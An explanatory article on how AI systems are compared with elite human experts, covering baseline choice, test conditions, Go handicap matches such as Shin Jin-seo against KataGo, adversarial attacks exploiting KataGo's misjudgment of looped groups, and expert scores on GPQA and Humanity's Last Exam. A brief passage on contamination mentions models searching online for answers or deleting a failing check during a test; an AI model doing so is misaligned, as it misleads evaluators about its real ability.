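# Comparing AI systems with elite human experts: how it is measured, and where gaps remain

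## What it means to compare an AI system with the best humans

Researchers have set computer programs against skilled people for decades, first at board games and more recently in mathematics, medicine, scientific research and paid office work. The method has changed little. People and a machine attempt the same tasks, and the machine's score is compared with the people's score, called the human baseline. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) recounts an early case in which TD-Gammon, an IBM backgammon program, lost a 40-game series to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point.

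Few comparisons are as clean as that one, in which Robertie had held a title, both sides played under the same rules, and those rules determined the score. People now claim that frontier models (the most capable general AI models available at a given date) are "human-level" or "superhuman", often in fields that have no champion and no agreed way of keeping score. Such a claim can be true when the model is compared with one group of people and false with another, and changing the time limit or the tools can also change whether it is true.

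### Which humans

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, complain that AI researchers often sample whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers, and then report one number for "the average person" or "the expert". A single number doesn't show how widely people differ within a group, or which of at least five possible groups was measured.

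The least demanding human baseline is the average adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. This baseline suits the paper's aim of tracking progress toward AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, but a hospital would learn little from it about whether a system can do a surgeon's job.

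The next comparison group is qualified professionals, who can be a weaker baseline than their title suggests. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, discusses a 2023 study in which raters compared doctors' answers to 195 questions on a public Reddit forum with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. The raters called 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, against 22% of the doctors'. Replies typed to strangers on a forum are a poor sample of what doctors can do. Collins advises readers to check how well the humans did before being impressed by the AI's result.

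An elite expert is a person near the top of a field, such as a champion or leading researcher. The line between elite experts and ordinary professionals is vague. For example, *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in AI research, recruited 24 people with experience directly related to the tasks, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They are a strong group by most standards, but not the 24 best researchers in the world.

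Competitive games are among the few fields where the best living person can be identified, because players have ratings. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports how an agent for an online strategy game performed against several grades of opponent. The agent won 82% of its games against all humans and 69.6% against humans with a rating of 100 or more. It won 189 games and lost 67 (74% won) against Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player ever, and won 32 and lost 18 (64% won) against shimatetsu, who shares the highest human rating. The paper calls the agent superhuman partly because of these last two records. "Superhuman" here means a clear edge over the best players, who still win about a quarter to a third of the games.

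The fifth comparator is a group of experts. A pooled expert score combines their results by voting, by averaging, or by counting every problem that at least one of them solved.

### How far the choice moves the baseline

Some arithmetic shows how much is at stake. Suppose that experts' scores on a test follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If n experts sit the test and the researcher reports only the best score, the expected baseline is μ + c(n)σ, where

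c(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. For n = 2 this works out to 1/√π, or about 0.56. The last column below applies the result to an invented test on which experts average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10.

| Experts tested | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Percentile among experts | Baseline on the invented test |
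|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50th | 60.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71st | 65.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 94th | 75.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99th | 85.1 |

A model's score of 70 on this test is well above the average expert's score, above the expected best score among two experts, and below the expected best score among ten.

Real scores may not be normally distributed, and in a field with a few extraordinary performers, the best of a hundred would be further above the average than the table shows. The maximum is also an unstable statistic. With ten experts, its standard deviation across samples is about 0.59σ, nearly twice that of the average. Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile of the human sample instead of its top score for their highest profile, partly because uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

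Luck also affects the baseline. In *TasteVal*, at least two experts attempt each task, and the better attempt becomes the baseline. Even if two experts are equally able, one will often do better on a given task by chance, so the baseline will be higher than their average score. A model exactly as able as either expert would therefore fall short of the baseline on average if it got one attempt at each task.

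Voting raises the bar by another route. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

So the vote is right 89.6% of the time, and with fifteen such experts it is right more than 99% of the time. Counting a problem as solved if any expert solves it raises the score even more. If ten experts each solve 30% of a set of problems, independently of one another, together they leave only 0.7¹⁰ of the set unsolved, which is under 3%. The baseline for these ten experts is therefore 30% if it is their average score, and about 97% if it counts every problem that any of them solved.

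These calculations depend mostly on the experts' judgments being independent, which is rarely true of experts who trained in the same tradition. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes fifteen experts who predicted the results of 50 A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a page to different visitors and sees which does better. The majority vote was right on 24 of the 50. The experts agreed with one another far more than with the actual results, and the correlation ρ between their judgments was 0.54. A standard formula for the effective number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives about 1.8 for these fifteen experts. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, about 1.85, so even a thousand more experts of the same kind would not raise the effective number to two.

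The paper attributes the vote's failure to shared error, but that seems to be only half of the explanation. Individually, the experts were right 48.5% of the time, and a majority vote improves accuracy only when the voters do better than chance. Fifteen people flipping coins independently would have done no better. For some tasks, then, experts may have no measurable advantage, and a model that beats them has only beaten chance. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) summarise older psychological research on when to expect real expertise in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a white paper from the evaluation company Forum AI. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that expert intuition is trustworthy where the environment has regularities to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Philip Tetlock's evidence indicates that long-range political prediction lacks both.

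### The conditions of the contest

After choosing the humans, a researcher must also decide what tasks each side faces and what resources it may use. Each of the following can bias the result.

- Task sample. Short questions with checkable answers tend to suit models, while tasks that lean on everyday knowledge have tended to suit people. Canaan and colleagues give the example of a video game: a person who sees a coin, a spider and a fire on the screen already has a fair idea which to collect, which to attack and which to avoid.
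- Time. A tight limit favours the side that reads and writes faster, usually the machine. A long one favours whichever side keeps improving with more hours. Long sessions also wear people down, whereas an algorithm can repeat a task without fatigue, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out.
- Tools, including the interface. OpenAI's agents for the video game Dota 2 received the health and attack values of every unit in sight as data, and a human player has to click on each unit to read them. DeepMind's StarCraft II agent beat two professionals while it could observe the whole map at once. After its developers made it move a camera around as people do, it lost a live match to one of them. That was a single match, so the camera may or may not explain the loss.
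- Attempts. Reporting the best of several tries flatters whoever gets them. Repeated play can also help humans find a weakness: when OpenAI opened its Dota 2 agent to the public for four days it won 99.4% of its competitive games, yet one team beat it ten times in a row.
- Money. A tester can spend heavily on computing for the model while paying the expert for an hour, or the reverse. Energy use might seem a natural common measure, but Canaan and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell how much of a person's energy goes into the game and how much into staying alive. They suggest that price could also serve, especially when the question is whether a machine might replace people.
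- Preparation. A model may have trained on more games or text than a person could get through in a lifetime. People bring an education and a working life. The researchers behind *TasteVal* paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field and writing a short literature review before seeing the task.
- Incentives. Participants on a flat fee may coast, which favours the machine, and a prize can correct that up to a point. More than 200 practitioners once guessed the results of eight A/B tests with a prize for six correct answers. They averaged 2.3, and nobody won. High stakes bring nerves too, and only the humans have those.
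- Scoring. An answer key gives an expert nothing for a sound approach with a slip at the end, and a human judge may reward fluent prose that a model produces at no effort. Automatic grading pulls testers toward whatever a machine can easily score.

Published comparisons often leave out details about the human participants and how they were tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they had, and any differences between the human test and the AI test. It also asks for a justification when the human summary figure is neither the mean nor the same statistic as the model's, as when a report compares the best of ten human scores with a model's average. Romero and colleagues note that reviews of human baselines have found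 small convenience samples, different questions for humans and models, and no reporting of uncertainty.

### Elicitation, scaffolds, contamination and saturation

Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model or a person to perform as well as possible on a test. For a model, this means rewording the instructions, having it do more reasoning before it answers, or allowing more attempts. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends tuning these settings on one part of the questions and taking the reported score from another part that testers have not looked at, so that they don't end up fitting the settings to the test. As a starting point, the guide suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

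People also need elicitation, such as instructions and training, and giving it to only one side can produce a false gap. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an earlier study in which humans outperformed language models on sentences with nested clauses, where a verb must agree with a noun many words back. The humans had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompts, the models matched or outperformed the humans, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the humans had faced.

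A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which it can run a program, read the output and try again. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, since that is what people use and developers often keep its components secret. They acknowledge the drawback that the score then depends partly on the scaffold, and compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when they pick up a calculator.

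Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can recall answers that the expert has to work out, which biases the comparison in the model's favour by an unknown amount. Testers reduce the risk by keeping questions private. A related problem arises during the test, when a model searches for the answers online or, in a programming task, removes a check that its code fails.

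A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates performers. Saturation is a particular problem for comparisons with the best humans. If ordinary professionals score 95 out of 100, a champion can lead them by at most five points, and a model that scores 97 could be as skilled as either group. The usual remedy is a harder test, but the old human baseline does not apply to the new test, so researchers have to recruit experts again.

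### Performance and competence

A score records what a system did on one occasion, but people who cite it usually care about an ability that should show up on other occasions too. Since Noam Chomsky's work on language in the 1960s, cognitive scientists have distinguished performance, which is how a system behaves when tested, from competence, which is the underlying knowledge or capacity.

Psychologist Chaz Firestone's 2020 paper *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* argued that researchers comparing people with machines had neglected this distinction, although those who study infants and animals depend on it. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support. This suggests that they expect things to fall but lack the motor control to act on that expectation. Working around a physical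 limitation can also confirm that a difference in competence is real. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, possibly because of their vocal tracts, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among human signers and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, a failure that his vocal tract could not explain.

Firestone proposes three ways to make a comparison "species-fair", and he draws each from an experiment on image recognition:

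1. Put human limits on the machine. Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a vision program call a cat a dog. When researchers passed the pictures through a model of the human retina first, the changes needed to fool the program became visible, and they made the cat look like a dog to people as well (at least at a brief glance).
2. Put the machine's limits on humans. Programs labelled some meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", which looked absurd until experimenters gave people the same short menu of labels. People then tended to agree with the programs more often than chance would predict.
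3. Give each side its own version of the task. People recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph down to some critical size, below which they suddenly fail. Programs showed no such sudden drop on patches that experimenters had selected using human viewers, but they did on patches selected for machines.

One worry is that this kind of reasoning can excuse any failure. For example, language models did well at analogy puzzles built on letter sequences, then got worse when experimenters shuffled the alphabet. Critics took the drop as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions, which is a separate skill, and that those models counted badly without a programming tool. Both sides accept the data but disagree about whether counting is part of the ability being tested, and no experiment settles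 that by itself.

Firestone's answer is that explanations other than a lack of ability can eventually be ruled out, as they were for Nim. His machine example was judging whether two shapes are the same. One type of vision network stayed near chance after a million training examples on a problem that people learn from six. Later work has made this example less convincing. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) re-examined visual reasoning tasks and reported that, contrary to earlier suggestions, a network might not need feedback connections, which the failing networks lacked, to solve them. A species-fair test narrows the possible explanations for a failure, but it seems unwise to rely on it for more than that.

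The opposite error is to read competence into a good score. A model that saw the test questions in training can score well without having the skill being tested, much as a student can by cheating. A good score can also reflect a narrower skill than people assume. People expect a Go champion to cope with a different board size or play passable chess, but Canaan and colleagues observe that most game-playing programs could do neither without further training. Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers guard against this error but forget the other one, so they discount a model's successes and take its failures at face value. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner describes a further bias, "anthropofabulation", in which critics judge machines against an inflated picture of what people can do. Measuring how well people actually perform corrects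 this bias.

### When equal conditions are the wrong aim

Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest is impossible, because only another person with a human history would be equal to a human opponent in every respect. That could be a reason to make the contest as equal as possible, but for many purposes there is a good case for doubting that equality is the right goal.

Critics objected that DeepMind's StarCraft agent controlled many units at once with inhuman efficiency. One defender replied that the research was meant to help with real problems, so a strategy that exploits the machine's advantages is a good thing. An employer would agree, since if a system reads ten thousand contracts overnight, the employer learns nothing useful by slowing it to a lawyer's pace. By the same logic, the machine's disadvantages also count. Canaan and colleagues note that a program that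 plays above human level but costs several times a person's wage to run will not replace anyone, and Burnell and colleagues point out that a system that books a flight in one minute is worth more than one that takes six hours. Firestone treats this engineering goal as separate from his own, which is to find out whether two minds work alike.

The conditions of a comparison should depend on the question. To find out whether a model has an ability that the best humans have, a researcher needs to give both sides matching information, similar preparation and enough attempts. If the question is who does a job better, both sides should work as they normally would, and the result should include cost and speed. This second kind of finding goes out of date sooner because prices, wages and software change. A company that finds a system cheaper this year still won't know whether the system could handle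 an unfamiliar case.

Many experts use AI in their everyday work, so comparing an AI system with an expert working alone is artificial. In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should measure teams of people and AI systems, because team results cannot be inferred from solo tests. They cite one study in which people and AI together appraised medical evidence more accurately than either did alone, and another in which improving the AI's solo accuracy could lower the team's results, because people found it harder to predict when it would be wrong. They partly accept the usual objection that team tests are expensive, and propose three tiers: cheap solo benchmarks for screening, simulated human partners for quick iteration, and trials with real participants, mainly for systems close to deployment.

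## Go and chess: measuring the gap after the machine has won

Go and chess allow a cleaner comparison between people and machines than almost any other activity. The rules are fixed, nobody disputes the result of a game, and rating lists show who the best players are. Contests in mathematics and programming share some of these features, as do races between robots and athletes, but most professional work has no final score. However, the machines are now so strong that the best humans almost never beat them on even terms, and such one-sided results give little information about how large the gap is.

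### How ratings work, and where they fail

Chess federations rank players by Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings is a prediction about results. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player with a lead of 200 points should therefore score 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76 per game.

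The formula can be inverted to estimate a lead from results. A player who scores a fraction p of the points has an estimated lead of 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)). This works well for players who are close in strength, but less well when one side wins almost every game. If a program wins all but one of 1,000 games against a champion, its estimated lead is about 1,200 points. With two losses, the estimate drops to 1,079, so one game changes it by about 120 points. With no losses, the estimate is infinite.

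The information that one game provides about the stronger side's rating lead is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is that side's probability of winning. One game between equals therefore provides about as much information as 250 games in which the stronger side wins 99.9% of the time, and no champion will lose thousands of games to make up the difference. Programs mostly play other programs and people mostly play people, so few games connect the two rating lists, and any gap estimated from the lists depends heavily on those few games.

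### From amateur to champion

Games on equal terms were informative while programs were passing through the range of human skill, which took about thirty years in chess. Mac Hack, a program written at MIT, entered human tournaments in 1967 and played like an ordinary amateur. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Champions remained competitive for some years afterwards, but in 2006 the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost 4–2 to a commercial program, Deep Fritz.

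Go programs started later than chess programs and reached champion level faster. Plaat (2026) recounts in *Learning to Play* that they became much stronger from 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations instead of trying to examine every move. They then stayed at about the level of a strong amateur for years, and experts thought that grandmaster play was at least a decade away. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that combined tree search with neural networks, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1. Go programs thus took roughly ten years to go from strong amateur to champion, and about thirty, as in chess, counting from the weak amateur programs of the 1980s.

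By the formula above, a 4–1 result suggests a lead of about 240 points, but with only five games, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 160 points in Lee's favour to more than 900 in AlphaGo's. There was little time to narrow this range with more games. In 2017 a newer AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, another champion, 3–0, and top professionals could no longer hope to win an even match.

### Handicaps as a measure

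Go players have long used handicaps to even out games between unequal opponents. The two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so in an even game White receives compensation points, called komi. In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and places two or more stones before White's first move, and White's komi drops to half a point. If the players keep adjusting the handicap until each wins about half of the games, its size measures the gap in strength between them, and every game is then close enough to be informative.

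In a 2026 interview in Lantz's *Go Lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse puts fair komi at about 7.5 points and a two-stone handicap at 18 or 18.5. psygo's *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations* finds that each further stone adds roughly 12 to 15 points. Players can also set the handicap directly in points, and Morse takes 35 points when he practises against a strong program. Chess players can also give odds by removing a pawn or a piece, but the steps are coarser.

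Both estimates are connected to KataGo, an open-source Go program that many regard as the strongest available. Its creator, David Wu, explains the design in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network takes a position and outputs a list of plausible moves and an estimate of who will win. A search then plays out the promising moves, applies the network to the resulting positions, and chooses a better move than the network alone would have. The program plays itself this way many times, and Wu trains the network to predict the stronger moves the search finds. KataGo also estimates the margin in points, so commentators can follow a handicap as it shrinks.

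### Shin against KataGo

In July 2026, ten years after Lee's match, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He took a two-stone handicap. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin chose two stones because he thought people cannot beat AI in an even game and three stones would have given him the advantage. He planned to avoid fights and protect his lead until the end.

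| Game | Result | Moves | Points Shin lost from a starting lead of 18.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Shin resigned, about 28.8 behind | 245 | about 47 |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 | 290 | 14 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 | 221 | 7 |

In the first game, KataGo's second move was an odd, distant approach to one of Shin's corner stones. Shin thought the move gave up about a point, but it took the game outside everything he had prepared. He later started a fight near the bottom of the board, lost five stones in a corner and never recovered.

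Two days later Shin led the game into one of the longest known corner sequences. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that he played more than 50 moves of it without a mistake, which settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications. Morse points out that Shin had memorised the answers from KataGo's own analysis. The program had no information that its opponent was a person who had memorised known patterns, and it evaluated the sequence as a hard problem that he would have to solve during the game. In the third game Shin left the standard sequences early, kept the play quiet and was never in danger.

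The two sides played under quite different conditions. Shin had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds a move. KataGo had no overall limit but had to play each move within 20 seconds, so it could use at most about 48 minutes in the 290-move game. It ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, according to the Korean daily 경향신문's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨*. These consumer cards first went on sale in 2020. The organisers also made KataGo stop computing during Shin's turns, as the Chinese daily 羊城晚报 reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

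Another restriction may have mattered as much as the hardware. KataGo has a mode for handicap games, which Wu, posting as lightvector, described in *KataGo new run* while he was training it. He had a version with a large search budget start at a disadvantage against a version with a small one, and gave the network an input indicating which side it was playing. The side with more search learned to play aggressively, as a strong human does when giving stones to a weaker player. Morse believes the organisers had turned this feature down for the match, which would help explain why KataGo put up so little resistance in the third game.

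Shin could study his opponent. The Korea Times reports that he spent months doing so, although after the first game Shin referred to his preparation "over the past month". He also had good reason to try hard, with fees of 150 million won (about $108,000), a bonus of 50 million won for each win, and a car for winning the series.

### What three games can show

Before the match, most of the evidence about two-stone games pointed the other way. FineArt, another top program, plays professionals online with the same handicap, and Morse estimates that it wins about 90% of the time, or slightly less against the very best. If Shin's chance had been 10% in each game, he would have won at least two out of three with probability

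3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or just under 3%. It therefore seems likely that Shin, under these conditions, was better than a typical professional in a casual online game with a minute per move. Whether the credit belongs to his skill, his preparation, the slow time limit or the restrictions on KataGo is impossible to tell from the result.

The series is much weaker evidence of the exact size of the gap. Shin's two wins in three games are compatible, at the 95% level, with any chance of winning a game between 9% and 99%. Estimating that chance to within ten percentage points would take about a hundred games, and the sponsors plan one match a year. Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones, and he had told reporters beforehand that he had never beaten an AI of similar strength in practice at that handicap, according to International Business Times'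 *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*.

The margins in the match may be a poor guide to how Shin would do against KataGo with a smaller handicap. A player who is far ahead will trade points for safety, and a program that is behind may not choose moves that reduce its losing margin. Shin gave up only seven points in the third game, about the value of komi, which suggests he could perhaps have kept the score close in a game where his only advantage was moving first. Morse makes this calculation but says he doesn't believe it. An even game would also test different skills, since Shin said afterwards that he won by defending, and that without the stones he would have to go back to fighting and create complications.

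The win probabilities on the broadcast need similar care. They showed Shin with about a 99% chance of winning at the start of each game, including the one he lost. A program that learns from playing itself estimates the result between two players of its own strength, rather than a human's chances against the program. Professionals who start from the same position against FineArt lose nine times out of ten.

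Results at other handicaps are mixed. 김 (2026) reports in a Korean newspaper article, *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리*, that many professionals could not beat KataGo with three stones in practice games, and at least one lost with four. But *Besu poji besu way to go?*, a forum post, records that the professional Nakane Naoyuki won a three-stone game during a 12-game match with KataGo. In *Code Name*, xela (2026) tallied some fast games between professionals and an AI from April 2026. The human lost on time with three stones, won with four, won one of three games with five, and won both games with six. A handicap that balances a five-hour game may be far too small for one that starts with five minutes on the clock. Two stones is therefore a reasonable estimate of the gap between Shin and this KataGo at this pace, and the gap is probably larger for most professionals in quick games.

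Several headlines omitted the handicap. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* is one, and the article's opening calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. The headline of the report by 김 likewise describes him as the first human to break through KataGo's wall, although the line below it mentions the two stones. Shin was the first human to win an official series against KataGo with a two-stone start. Other people had beaten the program in unofficial handicap games, and no human has closed the gap in ordinary even play. Shin thought his result did not compare with the single even game that Lee won against AlphaGo.

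### Losing to a weak player

A handicap measures the gap between a person and a program, but the program may still fall short of perfect play. Husna and Müller (2024), in *Analysing KataGo*, studied that shortfall by testing KataGo on endgame puzzles whose best moves a solver can compute. A program's mistakes matter much more if an opponent can find them and bring them about on purpose than if they are scattered at random.

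Tony Wang and colleagues at MIT, UC Berkeley and the Fund for Alignment Research trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. *Champion Model Is No Go* describes an early method, which tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon, as if it had already won, while the attacker was ahead on the official count. The attacker's moves were poor enough that a middling human player could have countered them. The researchers also found an attack that exploits a misjudgment of the position itself, which is harder to dismiss as a scoring technicality.

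The misjudgment concerns groups of stones that form a loop. In Go, a group dies when the opponent fills all the empty points next to it (its liberties). It is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces (eyes). When one group encircles another, the network often misjudges which will survive. Wu thinks part of the problem is a rule of thumb for telling real eyes from false ones, which works for ordinary groups but fails for loops, and loops are rare in the games that KataGo plays against itself. Another possible mechanism, discussed under the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, is that a network of this type may count liberties by passing totals from each stone to its neighbours, which can count the same liberties two or three times around a loop.

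Strong human players have since used the flaw to beat top programs, which is how the forum post got its title. Shin does not appear to have relied on the flaw.

Adding defences has helped, but only partly. Wu put many more looped groups into KataGo's training data, and he says it now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly. Yet the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes a game in which a new attacker beat a KataGo network that had received such training. The attacker placed stones inside KataGo's territory that correct play would have captured. From move 206 KataGo repeatedly offered two stones for capture, at first harmlessly. At move 263 the attacker made an eye at the top of the board, after which any further offer would save the attacker's whole group. KataGo made another offer at move 344. The attacker captured the stones, a rule against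 repeating an earlier position stopped KataGo from taking one back, and at move 347 the attacker had its second eye.

Wu considers the underlying problem unsolved. Groups can differ in their liberties, the size of their eyes and how many are fighting at once, and no training set covers every combination. A person can usually grasp the idea of a looped group from a few examples, while the network seems to need examples of nearly every variety.

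The attacks also expose a limit of ratings. Elo's formula places all players on one line, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. But KataGo beats champions, champions beat middling amateurs, and a middling amateur could beat the attacker, which beats KataGo. No set of Elo ratings can describe that cycle. A rating or a handicap can show that KataGo is far stronger than every human in ordinary play, but neither measures how it does against an opponent that looks for the positions KataGo handles worst instead of the best move.

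## Exam questions: how an expert score is obtained

A game of Go produces a result for both the human and the machine, but a model can answer thousands of exam questions without any person sitting the same test. The human score therefore has to come from a separate exercise, which researchers may have run for another purpose. A reader who sees "experts score 70%" beside a model's result usually can't tell who the experts were or whether they answered the same questions.

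### One test, several expert scores

GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023. People with a PhD, or working towards one, wrote questions in their own fields. Two other experts in the same field then tried each question, and the writer could revise it after the first expert's comments. Three people with similar training in other fields also tried it with web access. The researchers wanted questions that experts could answer but clever outsiders could not, even by searching the web.

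The experts who checked the questions also supplied the human baseline. On the wider set, they answered 65% of questions correctly and the outsiders 34%, according to figures quoted in *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*. Many of the experts' errors were mistakes on hard questions rather than disagreements with the official answer. Allowing for those mistakes raises their agreement with the answer key to 74%.

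Testers now mostly use a subset of 198 questions called Diamond. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that has collected human scores from the literature, lists two expert scores for Diamond.

| Questions | Who answered | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wider set | Experts who checked the questions | 65% |
| Wider set | PhD-level people from other fields | 34% |
| Diamond | Experts who checked the questions | 81.2% |
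| Diamond | PhD-level experts whom OpenAI recruited | 69.7% |
| Diamond | PhD-level people from other fields | 21.9% |

The difference between 81.2% and 69.7% probably has a lot to do with how the researchers chose the Diamond questions, since the choice depended partly on whether the expert validators had answered them correctly. Vals AI, a company that tests models, describes the Diamond questions as those that the validators answered correctly and that no more than one of three non-experts got right. Under that rule alone the validators would have scored 100%, but they scored 81.2%, so the researchers must also have included some questions that a validator missed, perhaps because the validator accepted the official answer after seeing it.

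The effect on the non-experts is easier to see. They scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from blind guessing with four options per question, because the researchers had thrown out most of the questions that non-experts got right.

A small model separates the two things that such a selection does to the experts' score. Suppose that a typical expert answers a given question correctly with probability p, which varies from question to question, and that the researchers keep only the questions that two validators both answered correctly. A new expert of the same ability should then score

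E[p³] / E[p²]

on the questions that remain, where E is the average over the original set. If p is 0.8 for half of the original questions and 0.5 for the other half, experts average 65% on the full set. On the selected questions a new expert would score about 72%, because the selection favours easier questions. The two validators would score 100%. The rise from 65% to 72% is real, and the rest comes from grading the validators on questions that the researchers kept because the validators got them right.

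OpenAI's recruits had no part in the selection, so 69.7% seems the better estimate of how well experts do on Diamond. The 11.5-point gap is in the direction the model predicts, but OpenAI's experts were different people and may have had less time or incentive to do well.

Testers mix these numbers up. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page attributes the 69.7% to the original GPQA paper. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page gives the experts' 65% in its description of Diamond, although that figure is for the wider set. A model can be "above expert level" or not depending on which number a tester picks. In the UK AI Security Institute's runs of December 2025, GPT-5.1 scored 65.2%, which is level with the 65% baseline and below the other two. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.7%, which is above the 69.7% baseline but well below the 81.2% one.

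Elicitation mattered in those runs too. GPT-5.1 finished in about two minutes, which suggests it did little reasoning before answering. Gemini 3 Pro took 70 minutes and scored 92.9%.

The strongest models now outscore experts whichever baseline is used. OpenAI, which uses a rounded expert baseline of 70%, reports that model scores rose from 39% to 92% in two years, with GPT-5.2 scoring the 92%. By 1 September 2026, the top scores on Vals AI's list were about 95%, and Vals AI had archived the test as saturated. A model that scores 95% misses about ten of the 198 questions, and some of those may have faulty answer keys.

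These models beat every published expert score for Diamond. The comparison also understates their lead over any single person, since each expert answered questions only in their own field. If the three sciences had equal shares of the wider set, a scientist who scored 65% in their own field and 34% in the other two would get about 44% overall. However, a question that outsiders cannot answer by looking it up may mainly test specialised knowledge, and a model is trained on far more text than any scientist has read. For this reason, *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* objects to treating the results as evidence about reasoning.

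### The 90% claim about Humanity's Last Exam

As models neared the top scores on older tests, harder ones were needed. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for the closed syllables in a verse of the Psalms, based on recent research into how medieval readers pronounced Hebrew. A prize pool of $500,000 paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

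A popular claim is that human experts score about 90% on Humanity's Last Exam. A company blog post by Bronsdon (2025), *Why AI Still Score Low on Humanity's Last Exam*, puts "human grad students" at nearly 90% and the best AI systems at barely 30%. In 2026, Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* repeated the 90% figure for experts "in their respective domains" and reported that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think held the AI record of 48.4% as of 12 February.

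Phan and colleagues do not appear to have measured a human baseline. They report accuracy for eight models but for no people. They recruited students from top American universities to solve a sample of the questions in full, but used the students' work to find errors and reported no score for them. Expert reviewers also went through two samples of 300 questions. After the second round, and after the question writers had replied to objections, the estimated rate of disagreement with the official answers was 15.4%. This does not amount to an expert score of about 85%, because the reviewers were assessing answers and hearing the question writers defend them, not answering the questions under exam conditions.

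It is unclear where the 90% came from. It may have been confused with the expert score for MMLU, an older exam covering many school and university subjects. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists that score as 89.8% and notes that the exam's creators estimated it.

There is reason to doubt that a real measurement would come out near 90%. Experts answering GPQA questions in their own fields scored 65%, and GPQA is meant to be easier than Humanity's Last Exam. Many questions on Humanity's Last Exam are so narrow that a specialist in the same subject could easily not know the answer. If each question were answered by the person who wrote it, the score would be close to 100% by construction, because every writer believed they knew the answer. But nobody seems to have properly tested how well experts do on each other's questions.

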